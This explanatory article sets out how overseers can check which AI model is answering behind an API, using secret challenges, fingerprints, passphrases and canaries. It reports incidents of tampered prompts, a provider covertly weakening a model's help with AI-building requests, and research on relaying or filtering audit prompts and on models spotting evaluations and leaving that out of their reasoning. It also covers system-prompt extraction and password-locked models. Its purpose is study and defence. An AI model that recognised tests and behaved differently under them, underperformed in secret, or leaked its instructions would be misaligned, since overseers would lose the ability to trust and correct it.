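# Secret challenges, fingerprints and canaries for checking which AI model is answering

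## What overseers see of a model, and how a different one could answer

Checking the identity of an AI model means establishing which model produced a given answer. This matters when people rely on a model that was evaluated earlier. For example, a regulator assesses a model for compliance, or a safety team tests it for dangerous behaviour, and people then use it for months, usually by sending text to a company's computers and reading the reply. The evaluation covered only the model that was tested, and nothing in the reply proves that the same model wrote it rather than a different one.

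A system's overseers are the people who answer for its conduct and who evaluated it for that reason. They can send a secret challenge, an input whose acceptable answers they already know. They can look for a fingerprint, a pattern of behaviour or of internal numbers that identifies a model, or plant a canary, an item whose appearance or disappearance reveals a leak or a change. They can also compare large samples of answers, or demand proof of the computation itself. All of these methods have to deal with the same difficulty, which is that an overseer sends text and gets text back without seeing what produced it.

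### How a model produces an answer

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that calculates with them. Training sets the weights. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and from the tokens so far it computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are logits. The software converts them into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the conversion as

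$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with logits of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the leading token has a probability of about 73%. At 0.5 it has 88%, and at 0.1 the other token almost never appears. Log probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities at a temperature of 1.

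One model can give two different answers to the same question, so an overseer learns very little from seeing a new answer. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. Companies process many users' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the arithmetic, as can the particular chip that runs it. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in 2025, and the log probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages throughout.

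Developers change a model's behaviour in several ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which alters its weights. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, for instance in 8 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory and money but slightly shifts the model's output probabilities. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's input, and it can change the answers a great deal without altering the weights.

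Most outsiders reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The served system is everything that shapes an answer: the weights, the system prompt, any filters, the sampling settings such as temperature, the serving software, and the routing that decides which machine handles which request. An overseer using an API observes only the served system as a whole.

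### Three levels of access

How much an overseer can find out depends first on what the provider lets them see. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual names for three levels of access. Black-box access gives only text, grey-box access adds log probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights.

An overseer who holds the weights can check whether they have changed by using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string. If the overseer records the hash on the day of the evaluation, recomputing it a year later will show whether the file has changed, but it won't show how much or whether the change matters.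 The hash also doesn't connect the file to any answer, so a provider could show an overseer the right file while another model answers the public.

Log probabilities, the middle case, carry far more information than the text, because each one is a finely graded number, while the text shows only which token was chosen. Only some providers return them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 log probabilities for each token, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models from more than 60 providers, 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach in their 2025 study returned them. Providers have a reason to withhold them. After researchers showed that they could reconstruct a model's full output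 distribution by manipulating a setting that biases the logits, several large providers removed or restricted that setting. Because the provider supplies the log probabilities, a dishonest one can fetch them from the genuine model when it suspects an audit.

An overseer who sees only text, or text and log probabilities, has to judge from samples whether the model has changed. The overseer usually starts by assuming that the served system produces answers with the same probabilities as the model it is supposed to be, then looks for evidence against that. The test can raise a false alarm, reporting a change when nothing has changed, or it can fail to report a real change, which is a missed detection. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and small error rates add up quickly under continuous monitoring. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour for a year on a model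 that never changes, would raise about 438 false alarms. The rate of missed detections is harder to estimate in advance because it depends on the size of the change, which the overseer does not know.

### Intended, substituted and tampered models

The intended model is the fixed-weight model that the overseers evaluated and believe they are using. A substituted model is a different model that answers some or all requests under the intended model's name. A tampered model is the intended model after an unauthorised change to its weights or standing instructions. Overseers generally need a reference model to tell these apart from outside, meaning a trusted copy of the intended model or trusted records of its answers.

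These definitions look clean until one tries them on real cases.

Cai and colleagues count a quantised copy of the intended model as a substitute, along with smaller models and models from unrelated families. This seems right, even though the copy mostly behaves like the original and a provider might sincerely regard it as the same product. Its stored numbers and hash are different, and its output probabilities differ slightly. Cai and colleagues also point out that quantisation might inadvertently affect safety, which is what the overseers' evaluation was supposed to settle. Which version counts as the substitute depends on which one the overseers evaluated. If they tested the 8-bit version, then that is the intended model, and the full-precision original would be the substitute.

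The same weights under a new system prompt are harder to classify, because the answer depends on who approved the prompt. If the people entitled to change the prompt approved the new one, the intended model is still answering, though the served system has changed. If someone added the same prompt without approval, the model has been tampered with. The weights and outputs are identical in both cases, so no test of the outputs can tell them apart.

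Evaluation results can stop applying to a model after a change its developer approved. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company had found no problem in weeks of internal testing. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two models later scored 3% lower with the line on one of a broader set of evaluations, and the company withdrew it after four days. The API was unaffected, so an overseer who checked those models through the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse programs.

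Now suppose a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. By the definition above this is substitution, though nine answers in ten are genuine. Over many requests the overseer sees a mixture:

$$P_{mixed}(y|x) = 0.9\,P_{spec}(y|x) + 0.1\,P_{alt}(y|x)$$

Here $P_{spec}$ gives the intended model's probabilities for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $P_{alt}$ gives the cheaper model's. Even if a challenge always exposed the cheaper model on reaching it, ten tries would all land on the intended model 35% of the time, and the overseer would need 29 tries to push that below 5%. These figures assume that the provider chooses at random which requests go to the cheaper model. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that watches for repeated prompts or well-known test questions and sends those to the intended model. Repeating a recognisable challenge gains nothing against such a provider.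 A pass shows that the intended model handled the challenge, but a different model may have handled the request before it.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Unapproved or faulty changes to deployed systems are well documented. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had three such changes in 2025.

In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change without asking for confirmation. xAI reverted it. Users could catch the instruction because xAI let anyone read its system prompts.

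On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone altered Grok's prompt again. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), admitted that it had bypassed the company's code review for prompts.

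xAI attributed the July incident to a code change rather than a person. An update to code upstream of Grok, made late on 7 July, reactivated obsolete instructions for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. xAI's engineers experimented on the prompt to find the lines responsible, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces three of those lines, including one instructing Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison looked for that line in the history of xAI's published system prompts, which the company updated by hand, and could not find it. Published prompts had quickly exposed the February change, but in July the published text differed from the text Grok was running on, so even a careful reader of the published text would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

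xAI traced all three incidents to Grok's instructions, so a hash of the weights would presumably have matched throughout. What gave the changes away was a readable prompt in one case and grotesque output in the other two. A quieter instruction, hidden from view, might have lasted a good deal longer.

### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve Claude, which caused problems for Anthropic in August and September 2025. The bugs involved no change of model or prompt, and they took weeks to diagnose.

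The routing bug began on 5 August, when some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that engineers had configured for a forthcoming, much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it far worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst single hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The share was close to 0.8% for most of the weeks in which the faults went unnoticed, though accounts of the delay often quote the 16% figure. At 0.8%, an overseer sending a hundred independent requests would have had only a 55% chance of hitting a misrouted one.

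The misrouted requests were also not independent of one another. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users were therefore affected repeatedly while others saw nothing, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Researchers have also measured a gap between two ways of accessing the same Gemini model, and others have audited APIs that resell access to well-known models.

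The other two bugs corrupted the choice of tokens. A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters showed up in English answers. A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

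Anthropic had the weights, the logs and the source code, and still struggled to find the bugs. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Willison (2025) quotes the company explaining that its privacy controls, which limit engineers' access to users' conversations, also kept them from examining the faulty answers. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

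### Who might be responsible

Cai and colleagues are mainly concerned with a provider that swaps models to save money. A smaller or quantised model costs less to run than a large one, and customers cannot see which one is running. The paper argues from this incentive and from simulated substitutions, and does not document a real provider doing it. Anthropic has said that it never lowers quality because of demand or load. A provider that did cheat would be the hardest opponent for any secret check, since it receives every challenge and controls every part of the served system.

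Providers can also alter answers as a matter of policy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system card (the document describing the model and its safety tests) disclosed that Anthropic would deliberately weaken the model's help with requests about building highly capable AI. The article *Behold Mythos!* quotes the methods: changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal calculations as it runs. Anthropic did not tell users when this happened. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports accusations of "secret sabotage" from researchers and developers, and Willison (2026) relays the company's apology and its promise to make the limits visible. This was hardly tampering by the definitions above, since the provider had authorised it and disclosed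 the policy. But an overseer who had evaluated Fable 5 on medical questions, for example, would have learned little about the answers AI researchers were getting.

An insider has narrower powers. The employees whom xAI blamed could change a prompt, but xAI had good reason to want them caught. A provider in that position can help an overseer by handing over hashes, logs and the prompt itself. An outside attacker might work through a compromised supplier or a poisoned update. In the 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues raise the possibility that such an attacker could plant a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. None of the companies blamed an outsider for the incidents described here.

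Sometimes the cause is an accidental fault. Nobody is trying to hide it, so simple checks have a fair chance of catching it if they run often enough and take the same route as real users' requests. But an overseer rarely knows at the outset what kind of cause they are facing. Nearly everything on record about who caused the 2025 incidents comes from xAI and Anthropic. An outsider may see only a period of odd or poor answers, whether the cause is a compiler bug, a cheaper model or an employee's meddling.

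## What passing a secret challenge would prove

Challenge and response is a standard way for one machine to check the identity of another. Take a bank and the chip in a payment card, which share a secret key, a long random number that nobody else has. The bank's computer picks a fresh random number and sends it to the chip. The chip combines that number with the key according to a public formula and sends back the result. The bank does the same calculation and compares the two. If $k$ is the key and $r$ is the random number, the reply is

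$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(r)$$

where MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that anyone with the key can compute quickly and that nobody knows a practical way to compute without it.

The random number has to be fresh because an eavesdropper may have recorded earlier exchanges and could replay an old reply if the bank reused its number. Guessing is impractical, since a guess at a 128-bit reply succeeds about once in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ attempts. The replies reveal nothing practical about the key, so the bank can use the same key for years and send its random numbers unencrypted. When the chip passes, the bank learns that something with access to the key calculated the reply after the bank chose the number.

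### What changes when the prover is a neural network

A language model has no such key, only its weights and its context, which is the text it is working on, including any system prompt. A chip can use a key internally without releasing it, but the servers that run a model need its weights to produce each token. Anyone who copies all the weights has a model that passes every challenge the original passes. If the overseers put a secret in the context instead, whoever runs the servers can read it.

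Overseers also have no formula for the right reply, so they have to run a reference model or look the answer up in earlier records. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they have to accept a range. Another model may well give an answer inside that range, since many models agree on most questions. Cryptographers have tried for decades to forge good authentication codes and failed, but nothing comparable protects a model's answer to a particular question.

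Without a key, overseers have to keep the challenge itself secret, so that the other side doesn't know which input is coming or which answer they expect. An overseer can't safely reuse a challenge once it becomes known, whereas a bank loses nothing when a stranger reads its random number.

### Committing to challenges in advance

Secret challenges are hard for outsiders to trust, because an overseer who reports that a provider failed one could have picked it after seeing which question produced an odd answer. A precommitted challenge removes that suspicion. The overseers write the challenge, the acceptable answers and the scoring rule in a file, add a long random string, and publish a hash of the file. Later they send the challenge, record the reply and publish the file. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the overseers wrote the file before they sent the challenge.

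The random string is needed because challenges are often short, and without it a provider could hash likely questions until one matched the published value. Cryptographers call a commitment "hiding" if it reveals nothing about its contents and "binding" if its maker can't later open it to reveal different contents.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* used a commitment in this way. The organisers released seven models, one of which had an undeclared trigger sentence for contestants to find. Before the launch, they published hashes of all seven models and a commitment to the answer, so they couldn't change the answer if somebody came close.

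In an auditing protocol from *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the provider commits to its model before the auditor draws the test cases, so it cannot choose a model to suit the tests.

Precommitment doesn't stop selective reporting. An overseer could publish a hundred hashes, send a hundred challenges and reveal only the three that the provider failed, so outsiders should insist on seeing all hundred. Overseers also have to retire each challenge after sending it, even if it is still unpublished, because the provider's logs now contain a copy. Once a challenge is public, it can also end up in the training data of later models. Continuous checking therefore needs a steady supply of new challenges, and overseers have to try each one on the reference model first.

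### The argument in four premises

Suppose a served system returns the expected answer to a secret challenge. The overseers want to conclude that users are getting the intended model. They need four premises:

1. The intended model gives the expected answer.
2. No substitute gives it.
3. The other side can neither recognise the challenge nor predict the answer.
4. Whatever answered the challenge also answers ordinary requests.

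The first premise matters most when a challenge fails, because without it the intended model could be the one that failed. The other three premises are needed to draw the conclusion from a pass.

### Does the intended model give the expected answer?

A model's answers to a challenge depend on how the provider serves it. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asked 165 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100" and compared how often each answer came up. In 34 cases, two providers on the gateway OpenRouter served nominally the same model. In ten of these, the two providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Some of these providers may have been running altered models, but Bruckner notes that updated weights, sanctioned quantisation or caching could also explain the difference. An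 overseer who recorded the expected answers at one provider and sent challenges to the other might have seen failures whichever explanation was right.

The forum post *the name is not the model* reports a larger gap. Its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to one Gemini model through two routes in the same week. Eleven graders scored the responses as harmful for 57% of the requests on one route and 12% on the other, and the gap persisted when both routes reported the same version string. If a challenge had relied on the model refusing something, whether the model passed would have depended on the route.

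Expected answers are therefore specific to a particular served system. *FLIPS* (2026), a fingerprinting method presented from a regulator's point of view, aims to identify the combination of weights, system prompt and sampling settings.

Some of the variation is avoidable. The *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of its governance team's papers describes Naci Cankaya's work on reproducing a model's outputs exactly. Most of the apparent randomness comes from how a developer arranges hardware and software. A verifier who knows the arrangement can reproduce it and get identical outputs, even on different hardware. Overseers who see only an API would need the provider to disclose the arrangement.

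### Could a substitute give the same answer?

Overseers can measure how often other known models pass a challenge, but nobody can try it on every model, least of all on those a provider has trained privately. When Bruckner set the pass mark so that false alarms and missed detections were equally common, both rates were 7.3%, so about one comparison in fourteen between different models counted as a match. That is good enough to catch a careless substitution, but a provider that wants to cheat would naturally choose a substitute that answers like the original.

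Some models are too similar for this kind of test to tell apart. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 away from an openly available Qwen model on Bruckner's scale, about the same as the typical distance between two halves of a single model's answers (0.140).

*Forty Questions* (2026) also identifies models from one-word answers, and 92 of the 96 endpoints it covers matched the claimed model. Of the other four, one was consistent with a different reasoning configuration, one was a substituted model, and two remain unresolved. The method picks the closest match from a catalogue of known models, so it could still match a lightly altered copy of the intended model to the original. The 92 results are therefore better evidence against wholesale substitution than against tampering.

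### Can the other side recognise a challenge?

Providers read every request before a model answers it, so they could recognize reused challenges and treat them differently from other requests. Meta did something similar with its public library of advertisements, according to a 2025 Reuters report that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scam advertisements, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

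Bruckner distinguishes providers by how hard they try to hide a swapped model. An oblivious provider swaps the model and ignores what customers send. A filtering provider looks for known test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. An emulating provider tries to imitate the genuine model's answers to any simple question. To counter filtering, Bruckner draws a fresh set of everyday questions for each audit and varies their wording, but he has not yet tested whether a model's pattern of answers survives rewording. The 240 one-word questions he recommends per audit would also look odd coming from a single account. *FLIPS* assumes that nobody is trying to detect the test, which is reasonable if the fault is accidental but not if the provider is dishonest.

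A provider could also ask a language model to spot the tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well that works in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models questions such as whether an interaction served a practical purpose or measured performance. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so later models probably do better still.

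Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because the questions specified what to look for. This doesn't help an overseer facing a filtering provider, since the provider would ask the same questions. Two other differences from real filtering do favour the overseer. The transcripts included the models' replies, whereas a filter has to act on the incoming message, and most of the tests were published benchmarks that weren't designed to look like ordinary traffic.

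A filter doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, because mistaking a real request for a test costs the provider little: it only has to answer one more request with the genuine model. Suppose the provider sends the most suspicious tenth of ordinary requests to that model. If the suspicion scores for tests and for real requests follow bell curves of the same width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.89 would catch about two-thirds of the tests, and the provider would keep nine-tenths of its savings.

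The model may also recognise tests without the provider's help, which matters if someone has altered it to behave well when tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that this ability increasingly affects black-box evaluations for deception and similar behaviour. A forum overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 became steadily more aware of tests during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers. It also suggests that some recent models may have learned to leave thoughts about being tested out of their written reasoning, in which case reading the reasoning would not reveal that a model had spotted the test.

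Overseers can respond by hiding the challenge from the provider. In a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, an outside evaluator tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The test therefore stays secret after use. Godinot and colleagues take another approach for systems that make yes-or-no decisions. They calculate that a provider could hide a one-point difference in how it treats two groups by changing two answers out of 400. Their protocol requires the provider to answer a much larger set of questions, and the auditor then fetches only some of the answers. A cryptographic technique conceals which ones, so the provider doesn't know which two answers to change.

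### Does the same model answer everyone else?

Even if the provider cannot distinguish a secret challenge from an ordinary prompt, the challenge may arrive through a channel that only evaluators use. The provider can then put one model behind that channel and another behind the public service. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes an AI equivalent in which a vendor fine-tunes a model for safety, sacrificing some performance, then reports the safety results but serves the version without the fine-tuning.

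One precaution is to send challenges the way users send requests, from ordinary accounts, at irregular times and by every route the provider offers. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors put some of the official audit's questions to the provider's public API as well. If the answers differ, that is evidence that the official audit did not cover what the public gets. This works only if the provider doesn't recognise the questions sent to the public API.

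### Relay and the two grandmasters

An amateur agrees to play two chess grandmasters by post, taking White against one and Black against the other. She waits for the grandmaster with White to open, plays that move against the other, and sends the reply back, so the grandmasters are playing each other. The amateur finishes with either two draws or a win and a loss, and anyone who saw only her results would think she was a very strong player.

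A relay can pass a secret challenge by forwarding it to the genuine model and returning the genuine answer. Thieves use the same method on cars with keyless entry. One holds a radio near the house where the key is, another stands beside the car with a second radio, and the car unlocks without anyone breaking its cryptography. Engineers can defend some devices by timing the reply, since a signal that travels further takes longer. Timing is much less useful with a language model, because forwarding the request might add only a few hundredths of a second to an answer that may take several seconds and whose speed varies with demand.

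Bruckner and Cai et al. both describe a filtering provider that relays challenges to the intended model. The provider needs only one genuine copy of that model, or an account with someone who has one. Making the challenge harder doesn't help, because the intended model is answering it.

A provider that can't recognise challenges would have to relay every request to the intended model to pass them, so its users would get that model too. Bruckner similarly argues that a provider that could match a model's answers to arbitrary questions would more or less be running that model. This reasoning doesn't cover a tamperer who cares about only a few topics and could forward every request to the genuine model, rewriting only the replies that mention a particular company. Such a system would pass nearly every challenge without recognising any of them.

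### How many challenges are enough?

Take again the provider that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, and suppose that the cheaper model fails 90% of challenges. Each challenge then has a 9% chance of exposing the substitution. Godinot and colleagues give a formula for audits that fits this case:

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

In their setting, $m/n$ is the share of audit answers that the provider has falsified, $k$ is the number of checks, and $q$ is the chance that the provider doesn't recognise a check. Here $m/n$ becomes 0.09. If the provider never recognises a challenge, $q$ is 1, and 32 challenges give a 95% chance of at least one failure. The number of challenges needed for that 95% chance rises quickly as the provider recognises more of them.

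| Share of challenges that the provider recognises and relays | Challenges needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Half | 66 |
| 90% | 332 |
| 99% | 3,328 |
| All | No number is enough |

The filter that catches two-thirds of tests would raise the number of tests needed to about 100. That is still practical, but the main difficulty is that the overseers don't know $q$. They can't estimate it from passes, because an honest provider and a provider with an excellent filter would both pass every test.

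The calculation also assumes that the intended model never fails. If it fails 1% of the time, an honest provider has a 28% chance of failing at least one of 32 challenges. If overseers allow one failure, the chance of a false alarm falls to 4%, but the chance of detecting the substitution drops to 84%. The formula also assumes that challenges are independent. Sticky routing, like Anthropic's in 2025, breaks that assumption if all the challenges come from one session. Statistical comparison of many answers can extract more information from mixed traffic than counting failures, but it also depends on $q$.

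### "Trust from afar"

*Trust from afar*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats challenge and response as a statistical test. The authors start by assuming that a trusted reference model is answering, and ask how many queries it takes to detect that something else is. They experiment with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and try the test on fine-tuned or compressed versions, a version with a backdoor, and a responder that switches between models.

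Detection depended more on the choice of challenges than on the kind of modification. The switching responder passed challenges built from repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. The backdoored version passed every ordinary kind of challenge, but a single query exposed it when the researchers designed their probes around the trigger. Overseers would rarely know the trigger. The organisers of the backdoor-recovery contest ran several published scanners on their own hidden model, and none of the scanners that could handle a language model detected the backdoor.

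The authors nonetheless conclude that no statistical test can rule out switching during an audit. The responder they caught was switching imperfectly. Now imagine one that knows when an audit is under way and uses the reference model throughout. Its answers have exactly the same probabilities as an honest provider's, so any test whatever raises an alarm equally often in both cases:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{switching}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest}) = \alpha$$

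If the overseers have set the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ at 5%, they flag the switching provider only 5% of the time, however many queries they send. This argument doesn't depend on model size, although the number of queries needed to expose a fine-tuned GPT-2 may be a poor guide to models thousands of times larger. The paper proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that each response came from a model the provider had committed to in advance, without revealing the model's weights.

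### Thieves, substituting providers and tamperers

Researchers who test model identity assume different opponents. A thief who runs a copied model under another name wants it to fail the owner's challenge. A provider that substitutes the wrong model wants that model to pass, and someone who tampers with a model wants the altered version to pass.

Relaying a challenge to the genuine model doesn't help a thief, because the genuine answer would incriminate them. A thief who recognised a challenge would instead send it to an unrelated model or refuse to answer. So an experiment in which thieves fail to escape detection by an owner's fingerprint is little evidence of whether a provider could pass the same check dishonestly, because nobody in the experiment had a reason to try. Bruckner adds that, in practice, a customer checking an untrusted provider can't plant marks in the model as its owner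 can.

Whether a challenge should survive fine-tuning also depends on its purpose. An owner wants a fingerprint that survives, since fine-tuning is likely the first thing a thief will try. Overseers checking for tampering need a challenge that the model will fail after fine-tuning, so if they borrow the owner's fingerprint, the altered model will probably pass.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a single compromised server could leak a model's weights or return manipulated answers. If the weights were stolen, a robust fingerprint might help the owner identify the copy months later. But on the compromised server, the same fingerprint would still confirm that the intended model was answering, even if the intruder was manipulating its answers.

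## Secrets given to the model, and how a model could recognise its overseers

The simplest way to give a language model a secret like a payment card's key is to tell it a passphrase. In the system prompt, the overseers instruct the model to answer a certain question with a certain string of characters. Later they ask the question through the public service and look for the string. This takes almost no effort, and it works even for an overseer who sees only text.

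### A passphrase in the system prompt

The operator who writes a system prompt can read it, as can the provider that processes it with every request and any gateway that passes it on. Users aren't supposed to see it, but they can ask the model for it because the text is in its context.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, measured how often models can be persuaded to reveal a secret. They took 363 models from the gateway OpenRouter, gave each a system prompt containing a random 16-character code, and told it never to reveal the code, even in a riddle or a translation. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get each model to print the code. Seventeen models were unusable, for example because they produced only audio. Of the remaining 346 models, 296 (86%) revealed the code. More than half of the successful attempts involved a language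 other than English, most often French.

The agent kept retrying the models that had not yet leaked the code, so the 86% describes what a persistent attacker can get. Ordinary users would see far fewer leaks, but a single leak is enough to compromise a passphrase. The 50 models that never leaked the code might still do so under techniques the agent didn't try.

Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have set up with their own instructions, were vulnerable to having those instructions extracted. *Just Ask* (2026), which used AI coding agents to extract system prompts from leading models, concludes that nobody can keep a prompt secret with current technology. Filters help somewhat. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes one that scores each query for how likely it is to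 be an extraction attempt. It catches blunt requests efficiently but is weaker against someone who adapts over several messages.

A passphrase for checking a model's identity would probably be harder to protect than the code in Serpa's experiment. The models in that experiment had to refuse everybody, but a model with a passphrase has to reveal it to its overseers, so it must judge who is asking.

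The experiment also shows a more basic problem, which is that a passphrase in a prompt identifies the prompt rather than the model. Serpa and colleagues used the same code throughout, so 296 different models returned the same secret. Anyone who can give a cheaper model the same prompt will get the right reply from it.

### Replaying the reply

A passphrase, unlike a payment card's reply, is the same every time, so anyone who has seen one exchange, in a log or over someone's shoulder, can repeat it. They don't need a language model, since a few lines of code could detect the question and return the passphrase.

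Some banks ask customers for only a few characters of a password, and overseers could do the same, though this would slow the leak of a passphrase rather than prevent it. If they ask for three randomly chosen characters of a 16-character passphrase each time, someone who has watched ten exchanges will have seen about 14 of the 16. A list of single-use codes is safer because a code can't be reused after the overseers have used it. But the whole list has to be in the prompt, where the provider can read it and a persistent user may be able to extract it.

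A passphrase can still reveal an accidental change. If an update replaces the approved system prompt with an old one, the passphrase disappears and the overseers find out. It would be less useful against someone who adds a line and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. An instruction like the one an xAI employee added to Grok's system prompt in February 2025 could leave a passphrase intact.

### A passphrase trained into the weights

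The developer can instead fine-tune the model on the question and its reply until the model gives the reply without any instruction in the prompt. Reading the prompt then doesn't reveal the secret, and copying the prompt to an unrelated model doesn't transfer it.

The secret is now part of the weights, though, so every copy contains it. A thief can copy it without knowing it exists, and a copy that an insider has altered may well keep it too. This helps owners, who use trained question-and-answer pairs as fingerprints to trace stolen copies, but it is a drawback for overseers, because a stolen or altered copy could pass their check. Training also doesn't prevent replay. Anyone who sees the reply in a log can put it in a substitute's system prompt.

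Researchers have also trained models to respond to a secret that the user supplies. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that show certain abilities only when a password is in the prompt. The models were built to test whether further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow subject. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations often worked too, though less reliably.

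Neither method needed the password. A password-locked model still contains the locked ability, so anyone who holds the weights can try to train the lock away, whereas an encrypted file is useless without the key. Overseers who use such a lock would have to test the model without the password as well as with it, because a model that someone has unlocked could still respond perfectly to the password.

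### How could a model tell that its developer is writing?

A password lets a model recognise the person who types it, which reverses the usual problem of checking which model is answering. A developer might want to give a model an instruction that it should refuse from anyone else, or to tell it truthfully that a situation is not a test. The model receives only tokens, some of which the surrounding software labels as the system prompt and others as the user's message. These labels are conventions that the model has to learn to respect in training. Serpa and colleagues cite research suggesting that models infer where a text comes from partly by how it sounds, whatever its label. If so, someone who writes like a developer has an advantage that labels cannot fully remove.

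Developers' published guidance deals with this mainly by telling models to be sceptical. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It explains that the company doesn't usually interject in conversations, and warns that people may imitate Anthropic to manipulate Claude. An Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an operator, as a customer would, because Claude is supposed to treat people according to their role in the conversation.

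How much proof a model needs that a message is genuine depends on the request. Anthropic wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause or stop, even if Claude disagrees, and notes that stopping is rarely harmful. A forged request to stop would therefore usually do little damage, but a forged message that persuaded a model to drop a safety rule could do a lot.

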